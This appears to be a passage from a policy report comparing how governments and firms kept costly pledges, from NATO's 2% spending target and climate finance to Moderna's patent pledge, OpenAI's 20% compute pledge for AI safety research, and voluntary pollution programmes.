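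Whether the members that fell short broke their promise depends on how one reads it. Spain rose from 0.92% to an estimated 1.28% over the decade. That was still far below the guideline, but the text said only that members would aim to move towards it, and Spain had done so. Other governments and most newspapers treated 2% as the promise, and on that reading nine members, including Iceland, missed the deadline.

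### Whether the promise or the threat moved spending

Several comparisons suggest that the threat of attack, more than the pledge, raised defence spending. NATO's defence ministers had already agreed on the same minimum of 2% of GDP in 2006, when few members feared an attack. Most European members then let their spending fall as a share of GDP. The financial crisis of 2008 was partly responsible, but the 2006 agreement clearly did not protect defence budgets in a calm period.

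Members that made the same promise in 2014 also behaved very differently. Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, started at 0.88%, slightly below Spain, and reached about 2% by 2018 and an estimated 2.85% by 2024. Spain is at the other end of the continent. The promise can't explain why the two countries diverged so far, since both made it, but their distance from Russia easily can.

Sweden is the closest thing to a comparison case, because it was not a NATO member in 2014 and did not make the pledge. It then spent a little over 1% of its output on defence. In March 2022, two months before it applied to join NATO, its government announced that it would raise spending to 2%. Spending reached an estimated 2.14% in 2024, the year Sweden joined. Sweden therefore responded to the invasion much as the signatories did.

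Sweden, however, probably chose 2% because by 2022 it had become the standard by which European politicians judged one another's defence budgets. The pledge may have had little effect on whether governments wanted to spend more, but a larger effect on how much they thought was enough and how quickly they could agree on it. NATO's annual figures also let journalists and opposition parties name the countries that were behind.

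American pressure could also have raised spending, even without a more dangerous Russia. Donald Trump repeatedly suggested that the United States might not defend members that spent too little, which amounted to a threat of punishment from the country whose protection the others valued most. But spending rose fairly slowly during his first term, from 2017 to 2021, compared with the rise after 2022. His return to office in 2025 coincided with both the last members reaching 2% and the adoption of a much higher target, but his influence is difficult to separate from that of the war.

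At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members committed to spending 5% of GDP on defence and related purposes by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, and up to 1.5% may go to related purposes such as infrastructure and cyber security. Members must submit annual plans showing a credible path to the target, which they will review in 2029. These plans improve on the 2014 pledge because they can show when a government is putting off the increase until the last few years. However, the category of related spending is broad enough that governments could meet part of the target by relabelling existing spending. Spain said at once that it could meet its military obligations by spending about 2.1%. Most of the leaders who agreed to the target will have left office before 2035.

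### What the three views explain

The UN roster fits the view that compliance when it is easy is weak evidence of compliance when it is hard. Joining required almost nothing of governments, more of them joined after the system had failed, and none of the 19 sent troops when they were needed. Alliances fit this view less well. Even by the lower estimate, states honour about half of their alliance commitments in war, and a government that only wanted the prestige of an alliance would seldom fight for it. Selection may explain much of this, in which case an alliance is useful for predicting help even if the treaty itself does little to make help more likely.

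These cases offer modest evidence that making a promise changes later conduct. The 2% pledge gave governments a common target and a public record of who met it, and these probably shaped the increases that followed the invasion. The stand-by system lacked the staff and joint plans that might have made refusal awkward. In 1994 a government could refuse the UN's request without abandoning any preparations, and because 18 others also refused, it had little reason to fear for its reputation. The readiness system's inspections may make a refusal more visible, but no mission as dangerous as Rwanda has yet tested them.

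Enforcement and the actions of others explain some of the remaining differences. Nobody could punish a country for staying out of Rwanda, while a NATO member that spent too little risked losing American protection. Ghana's wait for armoured vehicles also shows that a government's ability to keep its word can depend on what others provide. But Russia's invasion increased NATO members' spending because it made governments want the promised forces more, even though the pledge was no easier to enforce.

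As Russia became more dangerous, NATO members had more reason of their own to keep their promises, and their voters were readier to bear the expense. The rise in NATO spending after the 2022 invasion is therefore weak evidence that governments keep promises at a sacrifice. Governments on the stand-by list had more to lose by sending soldiers to Rwanda as the danger there grew, and nearly all the benefit would have gone to Rwandans. Their refusals in May 1994 are a closer guide to pledges that become harder to keep as danger grows and that mainly benefit other people.

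## Pledges of money, vaccines and computing power

A government that donates vaccine or a company that lends its computer chips to a research team can no longer use those resources itself. People dispute whether such pledges are kept once the promiser wants the resource back for its own use. In the four cases below, the promisers delivered late, narrowed the promise or reinterpreted it, but rarely refused outright, unlike the governments that refused to send troops to Rwanda.

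### $100 billion a year for the climate

At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. That was only about 0.2% of the rich countries' combined output, but most had to come from public budgets, and the deadline fell in the first year of the pandemic.

The usual figures come from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, which has tracked progress towards the goal since 2015 at the donors' request. The OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024) put the total for 2022 at $115.9 billion, the first above $100 billion. The total for 2021 was $89.6 billion, 7.6% more than in 2020, according to Down To Earth's *The goal may have been met in 2022, says OECD* (2023). That implies about $83 billion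 in 2020, the year the promise fell due. Even if the 2022 surplus counts towards the earlier years, donors were about $11 billion short of $300 billion over the three years.

Critics say these figures are too generous. The OECD counts direct government funding, the donors' share of lending by development banks, export credits, and private investment that public money helped to attract. IISD's *Developed Countries Surpass USD 100 Billion in Climate Finance in 2022* reports that public funds made up 80% of the 2022 total, or a little over $90 billion. Donors therefore passed $100 billion only by counting export credits and private investment. The original promise did allow private money, but a recipient government that had expected public funding got less than the headline total suggests.

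Loans are a bigger problem. They made up much of the total, according to Down To Earth's *Rich nations finally delivered on $100 billion climate finance pledge in 2022*, and the OECD counts them at face value. Suppose a donor lends $100 million without interest and gets it back after ten years. If money today is worth 5% more than money a year from now, the repayment is worth about $61 million today, so the donor has given away about $39 million. If the donor had charged a market rate of interest, it would have given away nothing, but the OECD would still count $100 million. Oxfam, which tries to count only the value given away and gives less weight to projects with a minor climate purpose, put the true figure for 2022 at no more than $35 billion.

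The OECD's count measures whether donors did what the 2009 text said, and they did, two years late. Oxfam's count is closer to what compliance cost them, and by that measure the promise was much cheaper to keep than it sounded.

The donors made the promise jointly and never agreed how much each would pay, so no one can show that any one government broke it. A country that contributed very little in 2020 could blame the others for the shortfall. The delay still eroded trust in the climate negotiations, according to *Rich nations met $100 bn climate finance goal two years late* (2024), an AFP report, just as governments were trying to agree on a larger goal.

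### Vaccine doses for poorer countries

COVAX was a scheme, led by the World Health Organization (WHO) and two vaccine alliances, to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them among countries. It aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Rich governments gave it money early on, but they also bought most of the first doses for their own people. In March 2021 India, where COVAX's largest supplier made its vaccine, held back exports as infections surged at home, and shipments to COVAX resumed only in November.

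Most promises to donate doses came after rich countries had vaccinated many of their own citizens. In June 2021 the leaders of the G7 promised 870 million doses over the following year, at least half by the end of 2021. The United States, the largest donor, had promised about 1.1 billion doses by September, all due within a year and most through COVAX.

How much governments gave up by donating doses changed quickly. In early 2021, donating a dose meant making a voter at home wait for one. By July, some donors had more than they could use, and an article in the British Medical Journal reported that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands faced throwing away tens of thousands of expiring doses. Then the more infectious Delta variant and booster campaigns gave governments a new reason to keep their doses.

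In October 2021 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 261 million doses delivered out of 1.8 billion that rich countries had promised, or 14%. The United States had delivered about 177 million, or 16% of its promise. These percentages show how little had arrived while vaccine was scarce, but they do not measure broken promises, because many of the missing doses were not yet due. COVAX delivered its billionth dose, counting both purchases and donations, in mid-January 2022, half the number it had hoped to deliver by then. It had supplied nearly 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

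Some donated doses were also hard to use. In November 2021 COVAX and African health bodies complained that most donors gave little notice and sent doses close to their expiry date. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said that poorer countries had turned down more than 100 million doses in December, mainly because they would expire too soon.

The United States had donated about 620 million doses by the autumn of 2022, a little over half of what it had promised to deliver by then. Many countries already had more vaccine than they could use, so the shortfall doesn't prove that the United States was unwilling to give. But the surplus also means that donors gave up little when they sent much of what they did deliver.

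### Moderna's patents

Moderna (2020) announced on 8 October 2020 that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight it. It also offered to license the patents after the pandemic. Moderna had not yet sold a product of its own. Its president, Stephen Hoge, explained that investors had started to notice that Moderna's patents might cover other companies' vaccines, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Won’t Enforce Covid Vaccine Patents During Pandemic* (2020).

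The pledge probably changed little at first. On the day of the pledge, Doctors Without Borders objected in *Moderna's decision not to enforce COVID-19 vaccine patents during pandemic isn't enough* (2020) that manufacturers also needed know-how and technology, which Moderna had not offered. Pfizer and BioNTech were already testing the main competing vaccine and had agreed to supply 30 million doses to the United Kingdom. They later accepted in court that they had not relied on the pledge when they decided to make their vaccine.

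Keeping the promise became expensive when COVID-19 vaccines started to bring in tens of billions of dollars, because Moderna was giving up any claim to royalties on its rivals' sales. On 7 March 2022 Moderna (2022) narrowed the pledge to vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries, but went further than the original by promising never to enforce the patents over those vaccines. It argued that supply was no longer a barrier everywhere else, and it expected other companies to respect its patents there.

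In August Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in the United States and Germany. It did not try to take their vaccine off the market, and it sought no damages for anything done before 8 March 2022. But in a parallel British case it reserved the right to argue that damages for later sales should reflect the head start its rivals had gained before that date.

Whether Moderna broke its promise depends partly on when the pandemic ended. Moderna argued that in the United Kingdom it had ended by July 2021, when vaccine was plentiful. Pfizer and BioNTech pointed to 5 May 2023, when the WHO ended its global health emergency. In *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc*, the English judge, Richards (2024), found that the pledge gave no clear end date but that, if he had to choose, he preferred the later date. If the pandemic ended then, Moderna kept its original promise for 17 of the 31 months it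 was meant to last.

Moderna still won on this point. Its announcement had ended with a standard warning to investors that forward-looking statements were "neither promises nor guarantees". Richards held that the warning covered the patent pledge and left Moderna free to change its mind. He also found no contract, because Moderna had made no offer in the legal sense and its rivals had neither accepted one nor given anything in return. The rivals therefore had Moderna's consent to use the patents only until 7 March 2022.

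Contreras (2024), in *Moderna’s U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, criticised the ruling for letting Moderna "renege" 14 months early because of wording that had almost certainly played no part in the company's thinking. He also thinks someone probably did rely on the pledge, since Pfizer would have set a different price if it had expected to pay royalties. His wider concern is that companies in computing, telecommunications and farming depend on similar patent pledges, which are worth much less if the owner can withdraw them at will. Richards answered that a manufacturer that needed certainty could have read the pledge as an invitation to ask Moderna for a binding agreement. That is sensible advice for anyone relying on a voluntary commitment, but it implies that the pledge alone was not a safe basis for investing in a factory.

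The patent dispute is unresolved. The UK Court of Appeal upheld one of Moderna's patents in August 2025, but an American patent board had ruled against two others earlier that year, according to Goodwin's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025). The American lawsuit was ongoing in April 2026, according to Reuters' *CureVac sues Moderna for patent infringement over COVID-19 vaccines* (2026).

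### OpenAI's 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" (quoted in Laptop Mag, *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan*, 2024). Compute means computing power, in practice time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The promise runs for four years, until July 2027. OpenAI also wanted those chips for new models and for its rapidly growing products.

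OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His sources were about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team got much less in the company's quarterly budgets and that executives routinely refused its requests for more.

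Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He did not say how much it had received. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, but such a summary is weak evidence for so precise a figure.

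Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Without Sutskever, they said, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. If they are right, the promise depended heavily on one executive's standing, a weaker safeguard than the staff and routines that are supposed to make an organisation keep its promises. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start, which would mean that OpenAI was not keeping its promise even in the months after the announcement.

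The sources may have had grievances. They also had reason to stay anonymous, because departing employees who criticised OpenAI risked losing their shares in it. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and promising rigorous testing, but did not mention the 20%.

In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its 20% commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman wrote in a post that the promise was to safety efforts "across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, 2024).

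OpenAI's reply is partly right, because OpenAI also said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement dedicated the compute to controlling superhuman AI. The reply widened that purpose to "safety", which can also include testing current products and filtering harmful requests. OpenAI needed to do that work anyway to sell its products. The reply included no figure for how much compute any team had received.

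### When late delivery defeats the purpose

| Pledge | Due | What made it costly | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries: $100 billion a year in climate finance | 2020 | Strained public budgets | About $83 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021, $115.9 billion in 2022 |
| United States: about 1.1 billion vaccine doses | September 2022 | Demand at home, including for boosters | About 177 million by October 2021, about 620 million by autumn 2022 |
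| Moderna: no enforcement of COVID-19 patents | Until the end of the pandemic (May 2023 by the WHO's emergency) | Lost royalties on rivals' sales | Kept in full for 17 months, then only for 92 countries |
| OpenAI: 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 | July 2027 | Chips wanted for products and new models | Nothing close to 20% by May 2024, according to unnamed sources; OpenAI says it is upholding the pledge |

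A late donor can truthfully say that it delivered everything it promised, but that total does not show how much the delay mattered. If a resource loses 1% of its remaining usefulness each month, a delivery that comes a year late keeps 0.99¹², or 89%, of its value. If it loses 10% a month, it keeps 0.9¹², or 28%.

Climate finance is closer to the first case, since a solar plant or a sea wall is still useful if it comes two years late, though the country has to go without it until then. Vaccines are closer to the second. Doses that arrive after a wave of infection are too late for the people who died in it, and doses that arrive a week before they expire may go unused.

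Research on controlling AI could lose its value even more abruptly. If it has to be finished before a company builds a dangerous model, compute that arrives later is of little use to that research. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether OpenAI might provide only 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. That schedule would satisfy the wording of the pledge.

A promise kept late is also weaker evidence that the promiser would put its promises ahead of its own needs, because a promiser that waits until it has a surplus never has to choose between them.

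### A percentage of what?

An outsider can't check the 20% pledge without knowing what the 20% refers to, over what period, and which work counts, even though it sounds more exact than a promise of "substantial resources". Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and gave the team the use of 2,000 of them in the first year. Without those details, an outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge.

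If the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, the team was due 20,000 chips, and the 2,000 it got were a tenth of that. If it meant 5% a year, adding up to 20%, the team was due 5,000 and got two-fifths of them. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, 2,000 might be all that was due so far. Kahn's source said the company never told the team which of these it meant.

The percentage also depends on which total is used. If the company's stock grows to 400,000 chips, 20% of the original stock is only 5% of the new one. The "1–2%" attributed to the New Yorker is similarly hard to interpret, because 2% of the larger stock would be 8% of the smaller one. And if the company already uses 18,000 chips to test and filter its products, it can add those to the team's 2,000 and announce that it has reached 20,000 without moving any chips to safety work.

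Climate finance has the same weakness. The Copenhagen agreement said that funding should be "new and additional", but governments never agreed on a baseline, so a donor could relabel its existing aid as climate finance. Moderna's pledge left out a different term, its end date, and the parties argued over that omission at trial.

A checkable version of OpenAI's pledge would have named a number of chips, the team that would control them, the date the team would get them, and an outsider who would publish the figure every quarter. A breach would have been much easier to see, which may be why companies seldom make such promises. The pledge might also have been wasteful if the team could not yet have used so many chips. A company can avoid this by promising fewer at first.

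### Money for AI safety since 2025

The largest later pledge has the same gaps. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation, committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", meaning protection against risks from AI. It set no deadline and did not say how much would go to each. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion, or 4% of the pledged amount, over the following year on several causes, including AI resilience. By then it had awarded $40.5 million to American non-profits, but from a separate fund for community groups.

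Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it can give away large sums only by selling shares or borrowing against them. The pledge will be easiest to keep while the company prospers. If a safety problem held back OpenAI's products, the shares would probably fall just when money for safety research was most needed.

A smaller pledge has made more progress. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, pays outside researchers to study how to keep AI systems under human control. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and backers including Anthropic and Amazon. OpenAI added £5.6 million in February 2026, when the fund had grown to £27 million and announced its first grants, to 60 projects. Funders usually pay such grants over the life of a project, so the announcement doesn't show how much the researchers had received.

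OpenAI can't take back money that an outside fund already holds, whereas under the 20% pledge its executives could reconsider the Superalignment team's compute every quarter. But the donation is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up a fifth of its chips while its own product teams were asking for them.

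## What firms in other industries did with voluntary pledges

Moderna's patent pledge shows what one company did after making a promise, but not what it would have done without one. Voluntary pollution programmes offer better evidence on that question, because hundreds of firms joined them and hundreds of similar firms did not. Researchers can compare the two groups directly in the United States, where most sizeable factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, since 1987, whether or not they joined a programme. The dispute is over whether joining changes what a firm does or only advertises what it already does.

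### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The code set no limits on pollution but called for "ongoing reduction" of waste. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could achieve this by using less office paper. Chief executives signed a yearly self-assessment that no outsider had to check, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

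King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental program, by following 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After 1990, members also improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The gap was modest, about a tenth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes.

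The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress. But King and Lenox compared 1990–96 with the previous three years and found that the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members. They suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to the firms outside it.

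Slow progress might be a reason for joining rather than a result of it, since a company that struggles to cut pollution has more to gain from other members' advice or from the protection that membership provides. To allow for this, King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. However, this comparison relies only on firms that changed status, and there were few of them, since membership grew only from 130 to 160.

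In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To address selection, they used instruments, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would take Dow less extra effort. If Dow then joined, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. Researchers can use plants that became members this way to estimate the programme's effect.

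By this method, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than non-members' comparable plants. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by 4% a year on average, so the gap equals about three and a half years of cuts at that rate. The gap doesn't mean that members polluted more than before.

The method would mislead if events in New Jersey affected Louisiana in some other way. If Dow's engineers applied what they learned in one plant to the other, Responsible Care would look better than it was, so this can't explain the bad result. But if Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the estimate would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to the programme. The estimate also varies with the sample. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found no reduction on average. It found an increase, of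 7–9% in air pollution per employee, only in some specifications. We can be fairly confident that Responsible Care did not reduce members' pollution in these years, but much less confident that it increased it.

The same researchers found a more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants over the same period and found that membership made accidents less likely. One possible explanation is that an explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its own workers, so members had a strong reason to use good safety advice, whereas most of the benefit of lower emissions goes to the neighbours.

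### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. It invited roughly 8,100 companies, and about 1,300 joined. Those that joined had accounted for over 60% of the releases in 1988. The EPA announced that the country had met the 50% goal in 1994, a year early.

Part of that success could not have come from the programme, because the EPA measured reductions from 1988, three years before it sent the first invitations. Companies faced no penalty for staying out or dropping out, and did not have to set a numerical target. The EPA also promised that joining would be "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that a company's decision would not affect how many inspections it received. Members got good publicity and a chance to exchange technical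 information.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, compared chemical firms that joined the programme with firms that did not. After correcting for selection, they attributed a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993 to the programme. Participation also lowered firms' current return on investment, which suggests that taking part was costly. But investors expected participants to be more profitable in the long run.

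Later work found that the programme had much less effect. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, looked only at companies that had joined. (This is Neha Khanna; Damon's co-author was Madhu Khanna.) Some of these companies' factories had told the EPA they were committing themselves, and others had not. Every factory shared in its parent's good publicity, so comparing the two groups removes much of the difference between companies that join and companies that don't. Releases from the 2,034 factories, which belonged to 197 companies, fell between 1991 and 1995, but Vidovic and Khanna could attribute none of the fall to a factory's participation.

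This comparison could miss an effect that reached the whole company. Suppose a firm with ten factories joins, three of them commit separately, and headquarters orders all ten to cut releases by 20%. Comparing the three with the other seven would show no effect, even if the programme caused the whole cut. Vidovic and Khanna report that another study, which also included factories of companies that never joined, found a significant decline. The disagreement about 33/50 is therefore partly about whom to compare the participants with. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the wider literature as divided between researchers who think such programmes are quite effective and others who think they are useless or worse.

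### Early and late joiners in the electricity industry

The Climate Challenge programme shows that signing a pledge can mean different things depending on when a firm signs. American electricity companies negotiated the programme with the Department of Energy, hoping to avoid compulsory limits on greenhouse gases. Each participant chose its own goal for 2000, reported its progress every year, and could leave "without penalty".

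Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Sixty-two signed a voluntary agreement at a ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, after helping to write its rules. Another 21 joined later, and 49 never did. The early joiners faced more pressure from environmentally minded politicians, were more visible to the public and had already spent more on pollution controls. The late joiners had spent less on those controls than the utilities that never joined.

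To deal with selection, Delmas and Montes-Sancho first used these and other characteristics to estimate how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all. They then tested whether that estimated likelihood, rather than the actual decision, predicted carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Early joiners cut their emissions rate by 14.1% relative to non-participants. Late joiners did not differ significantly from non-participants. Participants as a whole cut their rate by 1.6% relative to non-participants, which was also not a significant difference.

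The direction of the early joiners' result is more reliable than its size. In the study's worked example, a utility goes from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, which would be a fall of 70%, not 14.1%. The correction for selection is also imperfect, because political pressure could have led a utility both to sign early and to cut emissions, even if signing had no effect.

The date of joining still helped predict a firm's conduct, though. By October 1996 the government was announcing that participants had promised nearly half of the cuts that the United States had pledged internationally. A utility that joined after that could share the credit without doing much, and one that stayed out risked public criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group had put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

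### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Since the 1990s many companies have set their own targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. They found that 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them without saying how they had turned out.

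The success rate depends on how the companies that stopped reporting are counted. Leaving them out gives 633 out of 721, or 88%, while counting them all as failures gives 61%. The true rate is probably closer to 61%, since a company that met its target would usually want people to know.

Companies risked little by staying silent. The media had covered only three of the 88 disclosed failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction from investors or environmental rating agencies. Companies that announced new targets, by contrast, had received better coverage and higher ratings. A firm could therefore gain most of the reputational benefit by announcing a target and keep nearly all of it after missing the target.

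These targets were not a severe test, because companies chose them themselves and the pandemic made many of them easier to meet by cutting travel and production in the final year. The study also didn't compare these companies with others that had no targets, so it can't show how much effect the targets had.

### Banks that left when the politics changed

The cost of compliance rose much more clearly for banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. The United Nations launched the alliance in April 2021 with 43 banks, which promised to bring the emissions of the businesses they financed to net zero by 2050. Each had 18 months to set interim targets for 2030. More than 140 banks eventually joined. In 2021 climate pledges were popular with investors and governments, and the alliance let each bank choose how to meet its targets.

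Oil and gas became far more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Republican officials in several American states accused banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance of colluding against energy companies, opened investigations and threatened to withhold state business. Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump's re-election, and the other five largest American banks followed within five weeks. Large Canadian and Japanese banks also withdrew. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to relax the requirement to align their lending with a warming limit of 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and the alliance closed in October.

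Leaving broke no rule, and many banks said they would keep their own targets. Within three months of leaving, however, Wells Fargo abandoned its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050. The speed of the American departures fits the view that whether a firm keeps a pledge depends on what its rivals do. After Goldman left, each remaining American bank faced a larger share of the political attacks and had less reason to expect its competitors to turn down the same oil and gas business.

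Membership may not have changed lending much even while it was popular. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses detailed loan records from the euro area to compare banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that had not. It finds that the committed banks had not cut lending to the high-emission industries they had singled out any more than the other banks had. If so, the banks gave up little by belonging until membership became a political liability, at which point many of them left.

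### The Business Roundtable and the layoffs of 2020

In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group, promising to run their companies for the benefit of customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Seven months later the pandemic forced many of these companies to choose between paying staff and protecting profits.

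The studies reached different results on what the signatories did. Tyler Wry, a management scholar at the Wharton School, found that signatories were almost 20% more likely than other S&P 500 companies to announce layoffs or furloughs in March and April 2020, and less likely to donate to relief efforts. A study by KKS Advisors for the Test of Corporate Purpose initiative, published in September 2020, looked more broadly at how companies responded to the pandemic and to inequality. It found that signatories did no better than other large companies, but it did not find that they did worse.

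Differences between industries could explain some of the disagreement. The signatories included airlines and a large hotel group, which lost most of their customers in a few weeks and would probably have sent staff home even if they had not signed. The two studies therefore cannot show that signing made companies treat workers worse, but they are evidence against the claim that it made companies treat them better.

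The statement may never have been meant to change decisions. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, asked signatories who had approved it. Of the 48 companies that answered, 47 said their board had not approved it. Boards normally approve major policy changes, so the answers suggest that chief executives saw the statement as a description of what they already did. It also set no standard for layoffs, so a company that dismissed thousands of people could still say it had kept its word.

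### Nine vaccine makers wait for their results

On 8 September 2020, nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines promised not to seek approval or emergency authorisation until a phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, had shown their vaccine was safe and effective. President Trump had said a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November, and many Americans feared the government would approve one too early. A company that waited could lose the chance to be first in a market worth tens of billions of dollars.

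The leading companies kept the promise. Pfizer and BioNTech reported the first results of their phase 3 trial on 9 November and applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on 20 November. Moderna applied ten days later, also with phase 3 results. The Russian and Chinese governments had moved faster. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before phase 3 testing, and China began giving experimental vaccines to selected groups in July.

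The companies would probably have waited even without the pledge. In June the FDA had said it expected a vaccine to prevent disease, or make it less severe, in at least 50% of the people who received it, and only a large trial could show that. In October it told companies seeking emergency authorisation to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their final dose. That requirement, more than the pledge, ruled out an application before the election. A company that ignored it would have risked a refusal, and one that sold a harmful vaccine to millions of healthy people would have damaged its whole business.

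The pledge might have mattered if political pressure had led the FDA to lower its standards. The companies would then have had to choose between selling early and keeping their public promise. The agency held firm, so nobody learned what the companies would have done. Making the pledge jointly was sensible because it gave each company some assurance that eight of its rivals would wait too.

### Factory repairs in Bangladesh

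In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Two groups of clothing companies then promised to make their suppliers' factories safer.

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which most European brands joined, was a contract with two international trade unions. It required independent inspections with published results. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford repairs and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration and did so twice. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

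Walmart, Gap and other North American companies objected to the legal liability in the Accord and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The Alliance also inspected factories, published reports and cut off suppliers that didn't make repairs, but workers' unions could not enforce its members' promises.

By the end of 2018 the Accord reported that about 90% of the hazards found in its first inspections had been fixed, across about 1,600 factories. The Alliance, which covered more than 600, reported 93%. The similar rates are weak evidence that legal liability made no difference, because each programme calculated its own rate and the Alliance's figures were disputed. In 2016 four labour-rights groups examined 175 factories that supplied members of both programmes and said that the Alliance was describing factories as on track although many still lacked safe fire exits.

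Even so, both programmes led to far more repairs than the voluntary audits that had failed to prevent the collapse. In both, outside engineers checked the work, and a factory that delayed it could lose its largest customers. The Accord's extra penalties applied to the brands, and would have mattered most if a brand had wanted to stop paying or ignore problems. The Alliance's members may also have worked harder because the Accord was publishing its results, in some cases for the same buildings.

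### Monitoring without penalties, and penalties with monitoring

| Pledge | Who could check compliance | What a breach would cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | Outsiders, through compulsory emissions reports | Expulsion in theory, never used | No reduction in pollution attributable to membership; fewer accidents |
| 33/50 | Outsiders, through the same reports | Nothing | Releases fell; studies disagree on whether the programme helped |
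| Climate Challenge | The government reviewed companies' own reports | Nothing | Early joiners cut emissions, late joiners did not |
| Corporate targets for 2020 | Mostly the companies themselves | Almost nothing | 61% met, 8% missed, 31% disappeared |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | Outsiders, in part, through banks' reports | Loss of membership | Largest American banks left within five weeks; closed in 2025 |
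| Business Roundtable statement | Nobody, for lack of a standard | Nothing | Signatories treated workers no better than others, and perhaps worse |
| Vaccine makers' pledge | Regulators | Refusal of authorisation | Leading companies kept it |
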